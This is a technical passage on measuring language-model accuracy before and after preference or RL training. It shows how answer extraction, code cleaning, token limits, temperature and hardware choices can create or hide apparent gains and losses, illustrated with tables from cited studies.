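The extractors that read boxed answers show almost no format gain here. Gains measured with last-number extractors are about a quarter smaller than those measured with the fixed extractor, so the more flexible rule may understate the improvement on mathematics. The fixed extractor could slightly overstate it, though, because it found an answer in 95.3% of the base models' replies and 98.6% of the RL models'.

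### When training teaches an answer format

The MATH-500 and GSM8K results may understate how much format matters in mathematics, because those base models had already learned to box their answers. Chang and colleagues tested chat models on GSM8K with a prompt that asked for the answer after "####", a less familiar format. Their strict extractor took the first number after that marker. Their lenient one did the same but used the last number in the reply if there was no marked answer.

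| Model and prompt | Strict score, before → after RLVR | Strict gain | Lenient gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default prompt | 11.1% → 75.4% | 64.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded prompt | 54.4% → 74.5% | 20.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one solved example | 55.5% → 72.3% | 16.8 points | 3.6 points |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default prompt | 10.2% → 41.5% | 31.3 points | 5.2 points |
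| Qwen2.5-7B, default prompt | 77.7% → 91.6% | 13.9 points | −0.2 points |

Rewording the prompt cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's gain under the strict extractor from 64 points to 20, while its gain under the lenient extractor stayed at about four. The small model could already solve most of these problems but rarely wrote the marker. A large false gain can also occur when the starting point is a chat model, so using an SFT model as the "before" checkpoint doesn't remove the risk. In three settings, Chang and colleagues also had people judge whether each reply's final answer was correct. In all three, the gain under the strict extractor was larger than the gain in human-judged correctness.

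The same kind of training can make accuracy seem to fall when it has not. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to put its answers in a box, then asked it to use "####" instead. Before training, 95.45% of its replies included a number after that marker. In four of five training runs, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and almost all the replies without the marker used a box. In the fifth run, the share rose by 2.5 points. A strict extractor would mark most of the replies without the marker as wrong.

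Like a missing box, this is a failure to follow an instruction, not evidence of weaker mathematics. RLHF could plausibly have a similar effect, since it rewards a general style of reply that may override the format specified in a particular prompt. The size of the effect may be quite different, though, because the experiment used RLVR with one very specific format.

The 13.8 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained from the box-only reward in *Spurious Rewards* are harder to interpret. Some of the gain could come from the model boxing correct answers that it previously stated outside a box. But training also changed the model's weights, which may have affected how it reasoned or how often it finished a solution. Scoring the saved replies from both checkpoints with an extractor that accepts unboxed answers would help separate these explanations.

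### A loss that format only partly explains

Some accuracy losses remain when the answer format changes. *R3L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5 chat models on GSM8K before and after RLVR on competition problems, asking for the answer either in a box or between `<answer>` tags.

| Model and format | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, box | 73.8% | 57.6% | −16.2 |
| 1.5B, tags | 66.5% | 47.4% | −19.1 |
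| 7B, box | 92.3% | 91.5% | −0.8 |
| 7B, tags | 85.3% | 84.6% | −0.7 |

Comparing the boxed score before training with the tagged score afterward gives an apparent loss of 26.4 points for the 1.5B model and 7.7 for the 7B model. The change of format accounts for 7.0 points of the 7B model's loss, so nearly all of that loss is false. It accounts for only 7.3 points (28%) of the 1.5B model's loss, and the other 19.1 remain when both checkpoints use tags.

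Shi and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to training on problems very different from GSM8K's. The same RL method raised the 1.5B model's score in both formats when they trained it on GSM8K questions instead, which supports this explanation. The choice between boxes and tags is unlikely to explain the loss, since the loss appears with both. Someone would still have to read the replies to learn whether the trained model made more mistakes or more often stopped without giving an answer.

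### Does better grading remove prompt effects?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid scoring also causes much of the variation in scores between differently worded prompts. They gave seven chat models 12 differently worded prompts for each of six tests, and compared the usual scoring rules with a language model that judged whether each reply matched the correct answer.

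The usual scoring on ARC-Challenge compared the probabilities that the model gave to the answer options, rather than using its replies. Under this scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was only 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge, which is impossible with that standard deviation over 12 prompts and is probably a misprint.)

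Using a language model as the judge made much less difference in mathematics because the rules already worked well. The MATH grader put expressions in a standard form and checked whether they were algebraically equal. Hua and colleagues measured how consistently the prompts ranked the models, where 1 means the same order every time. The average was 0.959 with this grader and 0.965 with the judge. This is good evidence that a careful rule-based grader can be as stable as a language model, though a stable grader can still make the same mistake under every prompt.

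The study by Hua and colleagues is weaker evidence that prompts don't matter in mathematics, because it tested only chat models and mainly varied the wording and answer format. It didn't cover the cases discussed earlier where prompts had the largest effects, such as a base model without solved examples or a chat model pushed to answer immediately. A model's total score can also stay the same while many of its individual answers change. Human readers checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 MATH questions, and on 32% of the questions, whether the model answered correctly depended on which of the 12 prompts it received.

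A language model can be a useful judge of replies that simple rules can't parse. But if the judge sees the correct answer, it might pick that answer out of a reply that mentions several numbers, even when the reply's final answer is different. Lyu's readers avoided this problem because they saw only the question, the options and the reply.

### Checking a before-and-after comparison

A tester who reports the two scores suggested earlier, with and without the requested format, should also report each checkpoint's extraction rate. It's worth reading the replies on which the two extractors disagree and a random sample of the rest. Two extractors that use the same rule, like the two in Lyu's study that read only the last box, aren't an independent check on each other.

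The human readings can then correct the comparison. Chang and colleagues write the relationship as:

score = true accuracy + wrong answers accepted − right answers missed

All four terms are shares of all replies. Suppose a person reads 200 random replies from each checkpoint and finds that the program never accepted a wrong answer but missed a right one in 4% of the replies before RLHF and 12% of those after. These scoring errors alone would lower the later model's score by eight points relative to the earlier one's. With samples of this size, that figure is uncertain by about five points either way, so a reported loss of ten points might be mostly real or entirely due to scoring errors, and the tester would have to read more replies to find out which.

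## Extracting and running generated code

A math extractor only has to find one number or formula in a reply, but everything a code extractor passes on has to run. One leftover sentence of explanation makes the whole file invalid, so a correct program can fail every test. Stray text is very unlikely to pass a set of unit tests, so extraction mistakes in code almost always lower the score. They lower it most for the checkpoint whose replies look least like a bare program, which is usually the one with more chat training.

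### Two replies to one task

OpenAI built HumanEval for models that continue text, so the software pastes the reply after the prompt and runs the two together. In one problem, the model sees something like this (with a shortened description):

```
from typing import List

def below_zero(operations: List[int]) -> bool:
    """ Given deposits and withdrawals on an account that starts at
    zero, return True if the balance ever falls below zero. """
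```

A base model might continue with the rest of the function:

```
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance += op
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

A chat model often writes the whole function again in a fenced block, which in Markdown has three backticks above and below the code. It may add an explanation and a usage example:

````
Here is a function that keeps a running balance:

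```python
def below_zero(operations: List[int]) -> bool:
    balance = 0
    for op in operations:
        balance += op
        if balance < 0:
            return True
    return False
```

You can try it like this:

```python
print(below_zero([1, 2, -4]))
```
````

Both of these invented replies contain the same correct solution. Whether the second one passes depends on the software:

| What the software does with the chat reply | Result |
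|---|---|
| Pastes the whole reply after the prompt | Syntax error at "Here is a function" |
| Stops generation at a new line that starts with `def`, then pastes | Syntax error, because only the introduction and the opening fence remain |
| Runs the first block alone | Name error in most versions of Python, because the line that imports `List` was in the prompt |
| Pastes the last block after the prompt | Wrong answer, because the function contains only its description and returns nothing |
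| Pastes the first block after the prompt | Pass, because the complete function replaces the unfinished one |

Using the last block is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because Python runs the file without a syntax error and the log shows what looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

### Repairs, and which checkpoint they help

The oldest fix is to stop generation at certain strings, as Chen and colleagues did on HumanEval. This helps with a base model, which might otherwise go on to write another function, but it can cut off a chat model before it writes any code. Rescoring the saved replies can't fix this, because the code was never generated. It's safer to let both checkpoints finish and cut the base model's text afterward. *Accelerated Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Entropy Bounded Unmasking* (2025) applied its stop strings after generation.

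Extracting code from fenced blocks helps whichever checkpoint writes them, usually the later one. The same paper first scored the raw HumanEval replies of Dream 7B, a model that fills in text in parallel instead of from left to right. The score was about 8% below the developers' own figure because Dream sometimes put its code in a fenced block. Extracting the function reduced the gap to less than 2%.

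Asking for bare code doesn't reliably prevent the problem. In *CodeTransBenchmark*, Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues (2026) asked eight open models to translate programs between languages, and the models frequently ignored instructions about the output format. The team's extractor gives each line points for signs of code, such as brackets and keywords, and subtracts points for bullets or introductory phrases, so it can find code even when a fence is missing. The extraction method changed measured accuracy by an average of about 53% in relative terms.

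When a reply has several fenced code blocks, the extractor needs a rule for choosing one. The rule can lower a chat model's score, but it doesn't affect a base model that writes no fences. Taking the last block penalizes a model that ends with a usage example, while taking the first penalizes one that starts with an installation command or writes a draft and then corrects it. Choosing the block that defines the required function avoids most of these mistakes. If two blocks define it, the tester has to decide before seeing the scores which one counts.

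Restoring imports mainly helps a chat model that rewrites the function but leaves out the import lines above it. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* (2026) restores them by putting the HumanEval prompt back before cleaning the code. Repairing indentation can help either checkpoint. A chat model might give only the body of the function, starting at the left margin, and Python then rejects `return` because it is outside a function. A base model usually indents the body correctly, but some software strips the spaces from the start of every reply. This moves only the first line to the left, and Python rejects the next one.

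The tester can also write the opening fence at the start of the model's reply. A chat model then starts with code instead of an introduction, and generation from a base model can stop at the closing fence. But the model also can't plan in words first, which could hurt the later checkpoint more if it has learned to do so. The leaderboard for BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 harder programming tasks, marks models tested without such a prefix, because they may have reasoned before coding. A fence written in advance can also change the program itself, like the openings that Wang and colleagues supplied, which raised Olmo's HumanEval score and lowered Qwen's. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that an extractor that relies on this fence fails on some models.

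Even a perfect extractor can't help if the prompt leaves out something the tests need, such as the function name, because a correct function with the wrong name fails every test. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) gave a Qwen base model MBPP tasks without the function names, and the model solved 12.45% of them in at least one of 128 attempts, compared with 79.38% when the names were added. The prompts for both checkpoints therefore need to include the function name.

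Together, such choices can change a score by more than training does in many reported results. *dQwen3.5* (2026) retested published models with one fixed setup. Across 18 comparisons, the median difference from the published score was about two points, but two code scores fell by about 13 points: Dream-7B from 57.9% to 44.5% on HumanEval, and Dream-Coder-7B from 75.9% to 62.4% on MBPP. The paper attributes these gaps to different generation or post-processing choices in the developers' own scripts.

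### EvalPlus and BigCodeBench

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) introduced EvalPlus, a widely used program for testing generated code, in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* They cut most models' output at stop strings but took ChatGPT's and GPT-4's code from fenced blocks. They also raised ChatGPT's limit from 512 to 1,024 tokens on tasks with long descriptions, because it tended to repeat the description and could need more than 512 tokens to finish on about 11% of the problems.

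EvalPlus now generates, cleans and tests code with one command, and it uses different prompts for base and chat models. Chat prompts for these tasks often include an instruction to put the code in a Markdown code block. For example, *Eval*, a dataset on Hugging Face, contains HumanEval+ problems with a request for a self-contained Python script in such a block.

For models run locally, EvalPlus chooses the prompt by checking whether the tokenizer has a chat template. Some base models have one too, and EvalPlus tests them as chat models unless the tester adds `--force-base-prompt`. BigCodeBench uses the same check, and Ecosyste.ms' *BigCodeBench* page lists the equivalent option, `--direct_completion`. According to the BigCodeBench leaderboard, some instruction-tuned models lack a template in their tokenizer settings, so they could be tested as base models by mistake. If an SFT model has the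 template and its RLHF successor doesn't, the software could give them different prompts without warning.

BigCodeBench also has two versions of its tasks. "Complete" gives a detailed description inside the code, and any model can attempt it. "Instruct" gives only a brief request in ordinary language and is for chat models. A difference between a base model's Complete score and a chat model's Instruct score could therefore come from the task as well as the model.

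A wrong program can pass HumanEval's original tests. HumanEval+, which Liu, Xia and colleagues built with EvalPlus, has about 80 times as many tests. One task asks for the sorted common elements of two lists. ChatGPT's solution sorted them but then put them into a Python set, which doesn't keep their order, and it passed the original tests but failed the new ones. The extra tests can also change which model looks stronger. Phind-CodeLlama, an open code model, scored 71.3% to ChatGPT's 73.2% on HumanEval, but 67.1% to ChatGPT's 63.4% on HumanEval+. Weak tests could distort a comparison before and after RLHF in the same way if one checkpoint writes more programs that are nearly right.

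Both checkpoints also need the same version of the tests. When EvalPlus removed 21 broken tasks from MBPP+, its enlarged version of MBPP, it told users to expect scores about four points higher. Comparing a "before" score from an old paper with an "after" score from a newer one could show that gain without any training.

If the grading software counts every clean exit as a success, a program can pass by exiting before the tests run. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* guards against this by requiring a signal that its software writes only after the tests finish. The paper also checks the software on deliberately bad programs, including some that exit early and some that forge the signal.

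### Did GPT-4 get worse at programming in 2023?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the models 50 recent "easy" problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, and asked for only the code. They then sent each complete reply to the site's automatic judge and called it "directly executable" if the judge accepted it. From March to June, the share of accepted replies fell from 52% to 10% for GPT-4 and from 22% to 2% for GPT-3.5.

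Chen, Zaharia and Zou noted that the June versions put fences around the code, which made it fail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that the test penalized the newer model for trying to be helpful. They also wrote that the paper hadn't evaluated whether the code was correct. That isn't quite right, because LeetCode accepts a program only if it passes the site's tests. But a rejected reply could still contain a correct program, and the paper's first version didn't check for this.

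A later version did. Chen, Zaharia and Zou removed the text around the code and submitted it again:

| Model | Complete reply, March → June | Change | Code only, March → June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 52% → 10% | −42 | 52% → 70% | +18 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22% → 2% | −20 | 46% → 48% | +2 |

GPT-4's 42-point loss became an 18-point gain, an interaction of −60 points, so the fences and other extra text explain the whole reported fall. The evidence that GPT-4 improved is weaker, since 18 points is only nine problems out of 50. GPT-3.5 solved only one more problem than before.

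The June version of GPT-4 did not follow the instruction to give only the code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou still considered this a problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that such changes can break software built on the model. But the code fences would do no harm to someone reading the reply in a chat window.

The paper's result on prime numbers attracted more attention. GPT-4's accuracy on 500 questions such as "Is 17077 prime?" fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. *Fortune*'s headline for Confino's 2023 article was that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on a simple math problem. But every number in the test was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", while the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They concluded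 that all four models were equally bad at the task.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou later added non-prime numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June score is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer, but the March score is well above that. The choice of numbers probably explains why this result differs from Narayanan and Kapoor's. They had excluded numbers with a factor below 30. The revised paper drew its non-primes at random, so many were even or ended in 5, and the March version may have classified these easy cases correctly.

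The June version had also mostly stopped reasoning before it answered, although the prompt asked for step-by-step work. Its replies averaged about four characters, down from 821. Another test in the revised paper asked the models to count "happy" numbers, for which repeatedly summing the squares of the digits eventually gives 1. GPT-4's accuracy rose from 27.0% in March to 32.0% in June when the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, but fell from 83.6% to 35.2% when it did. A different prompt might recover this loss, but better extraction wouldn't, because the June replies were wrong.

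None of this shows what RLHF does, because OpenAI didn't publish what it had changed between the two versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou call the updates opaque, and Willison (2023), a software developer, suggested that the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute such changes to fine-tuning in general, which could mean preference training, more SFT or both.

### Checking a code score

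A tester can catch most of these problems by saving the complete replies and reporting a few numbers for each checkpoint. These are invented:

| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with no code | 1% | 1% |
| Syntax errors, before cleaning | 5% | 72% |
| Syntax errors, after cleaning | 3% | 4% |
| Score, before cleaning | 58% | 17% |
| Score, after cleaning | 59% | 55% |

The loss is 41 points with uncleaned replies but only four after cleaning. The jump in syntax errors shows that most of the larger loss came from text around the code.

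The first syntax check should use the exact file that the software would run, including the prompt. The body of a function isn't valid Python by itself, so checking the reply alone would make a base model look much worse than it is. The EvalPlus command `evalplus.syncheck` checks programs before and after cleaning and prints the faulty ones with the reason.

Replies with no code need to be counted separately because they may never be run. *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps* treats a reply as empty if nothing is left after cleaning, and doesn't run it. If such replies become more common after RLHF, reading the saved replies will show whether the model refuses more often, runs out of tokens while explaining, or writes code that the extractor deletes.

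It also helps to record how the extractor found each program. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) records this to separate formatting failures from reasoning failures. When models put code inside JSON, a structured data format, they sometimes wrote line breaks in a form that the software didn't convert back. Without a correction, almost no programs passed. *Beyond Pass Rate* (2026) keeps the raw replies and also records whether LeetCode reported a compile error, a wrong answer or an exceeded time limit.

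If the software deletes lines until the program runs, it may remove a mistake the model made, and the score will then be too high. The tester should read some of the programs that passed only after cleaning, and some that ran but gave wrong answers. If a program that gave wrong answers is missing its main function and the raw reply contains it, the extractor chose the wrong block.

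## Response length, token limits and sampling

Preference training often makes a model's replies longer. Accuracy can rise if the extra text is useful working, but a longer reply is also more likely to hit the token limit or to include other numbers after the answer. Preference training also tends to make the model's word choice more predictable, so the same temperature can suit one checkpoint better than the other.

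### Why replies get longer

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared SFT models with the same models after PPO. The average reply grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, a set of questions that need long answers, and from 203 to 257 tokens on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

The main cause was the reward models, which tended to score longer replies higher. Among replies of similar length, 2% of the improvement in reward remained on WebGPT and 53% on Stack Exchange. The team also ran PPO with a reward based only on length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model to the SFT model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary PPO model.

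DPO has no separate reward model, but Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, argue that its formula also favors length. DPO trains the model to increase this margin:

margin = β · Σ log(p_new / p_old) over the preferred reply − β · Σ log(p_new / p_old) over the rejected reply

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the model in training and the starting model assign to each token, and β is a constant. Because the formula sums over tokens instead of averaging, a long preferred reply can count for more than a short one of the same quality.

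Lu and colleagues tested the SFT model Tulu2-13B before and after DPO. Its average reply to general chat prompts grew from 262 tokens to 372, and its GSM8K score rose from 40.6% to 43.4%. The longer replies may not explain the higher score, since nobody measured the length of the GSM8K solutions. DPO hardly changed the length of Llama3-8B-Instruct's replies (421 tokens before and 422 after), probably because Meta had already put that model through RLHF. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) found that PPO tended to make replies more concise, while DPO often made them less so. Testers therefore need to measure reply length on the benchmark itself.

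### Replies that reach the token limit

If a reply hits the token limit before the model states its answer, no extractor can recover the answer. In one test in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026), the extractor failed on 9.8% of replies with a limit of 1,024 tokens and on 3.3% with a limit of 5,120. Almost all the failures at the lower limit were unfinished replies.

The share of unfinished replies puts bounds on the damage. These numbers are invented:

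| | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reported accuracy | 60% | 54% |
| Replies that hit the limit, all marked wrong | 2% | 12% |
| Possible accuracy without a limit | 60–62% | 54–66% |

The reported loss is six points, but the real change could be anywhere from a loss of eight to a gain of six. A gain of six is unlikely, because models tend to write their longest responses to the questions that are hardest for them.

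Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, show how far the limit can change a comparison. They trained Qwen3.5-4B by RLVR on math problems, stopping every training reply at about 8,000 tokens, and then tested it on AIME, a high school competition:

| Token limit in the test | Accuracy before RLVR | Replies cut off before RLVR | Accuracy after RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2k | 0.0% | 100% | 1.1% |
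| 4k | 0.3% | 100% | 22.7% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 95% | 50.4% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 67% | 56.5% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 33% | 56.5% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 7% | 56.5% |

RLVR seems to raise accuracy by 41 points with a limit of 8k tokens but lower it by 22 with a limit of 64k. This reversal appeared in all 18 main training runs, which covered three small models. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports a similar trade-off after training with a limit of 1,024 tokens. The share of training problems solved within the limit rose from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy with a much higher limit fell from 49.1% to 39.1%.

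An accuracy gain measured at a low token limit may still reflect better problem solving. Zavidnyi and colleagues took the original model's unfinished replies at 4k tokens, ended the reasoning and forced an immediate answer. On AIME this added only 8.9 points, while training with a 4k limit had added 34.8, so the trained model had learned to solve more problems within the limit. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the forced answers added 56.2 points, so the original model could often have answered but ran out of tokens first.

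Stopping early doesn't fully explain the loss at 64k either. When the team removed the trained model's answer, added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times per question, its AIME accuracy at 64k didn't change.

A score can rise both because more replies finish within the token limit and because finished replies become more accurate. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which about 40% of replies initially hit an 8K-token limit. Overall accuracy rose early on because more replies finished, and accuracy among finished replies began to improve only after step 100.

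RLVR shortened replies in Zavidnyi and colleagues' experiments, so a low token limit lowered measured accuracy more before training than after. If RLHF lengthens replies, a low limit will lower measured accuracy more after training and can create a false drop in accuracy.

### Text after the answer

An extractor that takes the last number or option can misread even a complete reply. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found this error in their own work. They had fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, and their prompts asked for a last line of the form "The answer is" followed by a letter. But their scorer ignored that line and took the last option mentioned anywhere in the reply. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of the wrong options.

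The first version of the scorer hurt the original model, which wrote more, and favored the terse fine-tuned one, giving it a false advantage of 29.8 points on one test. Kirouane and Petrocheilos changed the scorer to read the requested line first and search the rest of the reply only if that line was missing. They report that this removed the advantage but don't give the corrected difference.

The training in that study was SFT, which shortened the replies. RLHF that lengthens replies would reverse the error and make the post-RLHF model look worse.

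A grader that looks for the requested answer line first still has to handle replies that don't have one. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), between 4% and 9% of replies to GSM8K-style questions needed the last-number rule, which takes the last number in a reply as the answer, depending on the prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the model calculated that −1 artists were left in a room, noted that this was impossible, and concluded that the answer was unknown. A last-number rule would record a number the model had rejected as its answer.

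Another problem is that base models often keep writing after they answer. Given eight solved examples, a base model may correctly find that Janet makes $18 a day, then continue the pattern by inventing a question about, say, five boxes of 12 pencils. It answers that too, and the last-number extractor returns 60 instead of 18. A higher token limit makes this worse because the model has room to invent more questions. If a base model's score falls as the limit rises, the ends of its replies are worth checking.

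A base model may answer in 80 tokens and then invent new questions until it hits the limit. The usual remedy is to stop generation when the model writes "Question:" or whatever label the examples use. As with code, it's safer to cut the saved replies afterward, since a chat model might use the same word in a heading. The tester should also count replies that hit the limit after giving an answer separately from unfinished ones.

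### Is extra length a confound?

Suppose RLHF raises accuracy by five points and doubles solution length. One view is that the tester should remove the effect of length before crediting RLHF. Longer replies cost more to generate, and the SFT model might have done equally well if prompted for more detailed working. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward also shows how much apparent improvement can come from length.

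But the judges in that experiment compared the general quality of two replies, and a judge can mistake length for quality. A math grader checks only the final answer, so padding doesn't raise the score. If a model gets more answers right because it now writes out steps it used to skip, cutting its replies to the length of the SFT model's would remove a real improvement. Singhal and colleagues allow that length may be a legitimate thing to optimize.

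Comparing only replies of similar length doesn't remove the confound, because harder questions lead to longer replies. A 300-token reply from a concise model may therefore be an attempt at a harder question than a 300-token reply from a wordy one. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that longer replies were more often wrong, even when complete. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the original model was right 82.5% of the time when its reasoning was under 400 words and 72.3% when it was longer. These results don't show that writing more caused the mistakes.

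Asking both models for short answers can also change what the test measures. When Kirouane and Petrocheilos asked for only a letter, an apparent three-point loss on common-sense questions became a gain of 1.7 points. On logic questions, the same request lowered the original model's accuracy to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

For a claim about mathematical ability, it makes more sense to give both models enough tokens to finish and to report their average response lengths beside their scores. Equal token limits are the right test for someone who has a fixed number of tokens to use and wants to know which model is more accurate within that limit.

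### One temperature for two models

*More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) used perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between at each step, to measure how predictable two small Pythia models became. The 1.4B model's perplexity fell from 7.10 to 6.32 after SFT, then to 6.25 with PPO or 6.15 with DPO. The 2.8B model's perplexity fell from 6.78 to 6.64 after SFT, then to 6.43 with PPO or 6.40 with DPO. Preference training caused most of the drop in the 2.8B model but only a small part of it in the 1.4B model. The prompts were toxic, so the size of the change may differ in mathematics.

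To see why this matters, take one step in a solution where the model chooses between a right token and a wrong one. Suppose the right token has a probability of 70% before RLHF and 95% after. Using the temperature rule from earlier, these are the chances of choosing it:

| Temperature | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 99.7% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 100% |

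At temperature 1, the later model is 25 points more reliable at this step. With greedy decoding, there is no difference.

RLVR can also make a model's output less random at a given temperature. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), the RL-trained model needed a temperature of 0.9 on one benchmark to be as random as the base model was at 0.6. The base model's accuracy dropped at temperatures above 1.0, while the RL-trained model's stayed fairly stable.

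The best temperature also depends on how the tester uses the replies. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, took many replies to each MATH question and used the most common answer. The base version of Mistral-7B did best at the lowest temperatures, the instruction-tuned version at higher ones, and a version fine-tuned for mathematics at the highest. With fewer replies per question, lower temperatures tended to do better. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) likewise recommends choosing the temperature for the number of attempts, and finds that mixing several temperatures usually adds little. A temperature chosen for pass@20 may therefore be a poor choice for pass@1. (Anthropic's early RLHF work includes a temperature scan, which a later section examines.)

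Sampling settings other than temperature can also favor one checkpoint. Kirouane and Petrocheilos tried a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. It lowered the original model's score by 0.4 points and the fine-tuned model's by 9.7.

### How much the settings moved published results

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500, changing one setting at a time:

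| Setting | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs | 5 to 15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top_p, which excludes the least likely tokens | Up to 8 points |
| Hardware | Up to 8 points on AIME |
| Test software | None for one model, 4.5 points for another on AIME |
| Token limit | Lower limits reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied with the model and test |
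| Prompt | Models did best with a math prompt in their chat template, and instruction-tuned models lost most without the template |

The largest effects come from very small tests. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The paper calls the seed figures standard deviations, but 15 points is too large for a standard deviation on 30 questions, and none of those in its main results is above nine. The 15-point figure is more likely the gap between the best and worst runs.

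The team then retested published RL models and the models they started from. They tuned the sampling settings for each model and averaged ten runs on AIME and three on MATH-500. Some of the results, as percentages before → after RL:

| Model after RL | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 28.7 → 28.9 | 22.3 → 21.3 | 84.9 → 85.1 |
| L1-Max | 28.7 → 27.7 | 22.3 → 21.0 | 84.9 → 84.7 |
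| STILL-3 | 28.7 → 34.7 | 22.3 → 24.0 | 84.9 → 86.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 → 37.0 | 22.3 → 30.3 | 84.9 → 87.8 |
| Light-R1 | 52.3 → 53.0 | 39.0 → 41.0 | 94.1 → 93.5 |
| Oat-Zero 7B | 20.7 → 28.0 | 8.7 → 8.8 | 64.3 → 79.4 |

The Open-RS models were reported to gain 10 to 15 points on several tests, but they showed no significant improvement in the retest. Nor did STILL-3, Light-R1 or the L1 models, though the L1 training was meant more to shorten replies than to raise accuracy. The retest confirmed DeepScaleR's gains and Oat-Zero's 15-point gain on MATH-500, but Oat-Zero, which was trained from a base model, gained almost nothing on AIME 2025.

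Better testing therefore removed some of the published gains and confirmed others. Ameya Prabhu worked on both this study and the essay by Chandak and colleagues on badly tested starting models, so the two aren't fully independent. The retest covers RLVR, not RLHF.

Accuracy can vary with hardware even under greedy decoding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which can change with the chip or batch size. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) tested greedy decoding on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, using a common 16-bit number format. The standard deviation of accuracy was 9.2 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 on MATH-500 for a 7B reasoning model, and 1.7 and 0.8 for an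 ordinary 7B chat model. Calculating in a 32-bit format nearly eliminated the variation. The reasoning model writes much longer replies, which give rounding differences more chances to change a token, so RLHF that lengthens replies could also make the later score less repeatable.

Repeating a test also can't show how much the result depends on the particular training run. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained one model three times, changing only the random seed, and it scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%.

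### Testing both models

The most informative result is a plot of accuracy against token limit, with one line for each checkpoint. The tester only has to generate each reply once, with a generous limit, then cut the saved text at lower limits and score it again. The limit isn't normally part of the model's input, so the shortened text is what the model would have produced under the lower limit.

If the gap between the lines closes as the limit rises, unfinished replies probably caused it. If the gap stays the same after both lines have leveled off, the token limit does not explain it. If the lines cross, as they did for Zavidnyi and colleagues, the report should give the limits at which each model leads. If a line is still rising at the highest limit, the test stopped too early to measure what that model can do.

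The tester should report the share of unfinished replies at each limit. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) adds a useful check:

effect of unfinished replies = share unfinished × (their accuracy − accuracy of finished replies)

The reported score can differ from the accuracy of the finished replies alone. The paper flags any result where the two differ by at least four points. For one reasoning model, the gap on one test was still almost 22 points after the researchers raised the token limit. Calculating the gap for the checkpoints before and after RLHF shows whether unfinished replies affect one score more than the other, though finished replies may come from easier questions.

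The tester can tune each model's sampling temperature on practice questions, then run the real test both at each model's own best temperature and at one shared temperature. Both models should run on the same hardware with the same batch size, and each score should be an average over several seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten seeds for a test as small as AIME. If RLHF lowers accuracy at the shared temperature but not when each model uses its own best one, the tester should report that the later model needs a different temperature.

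## Testing whether a difference is real

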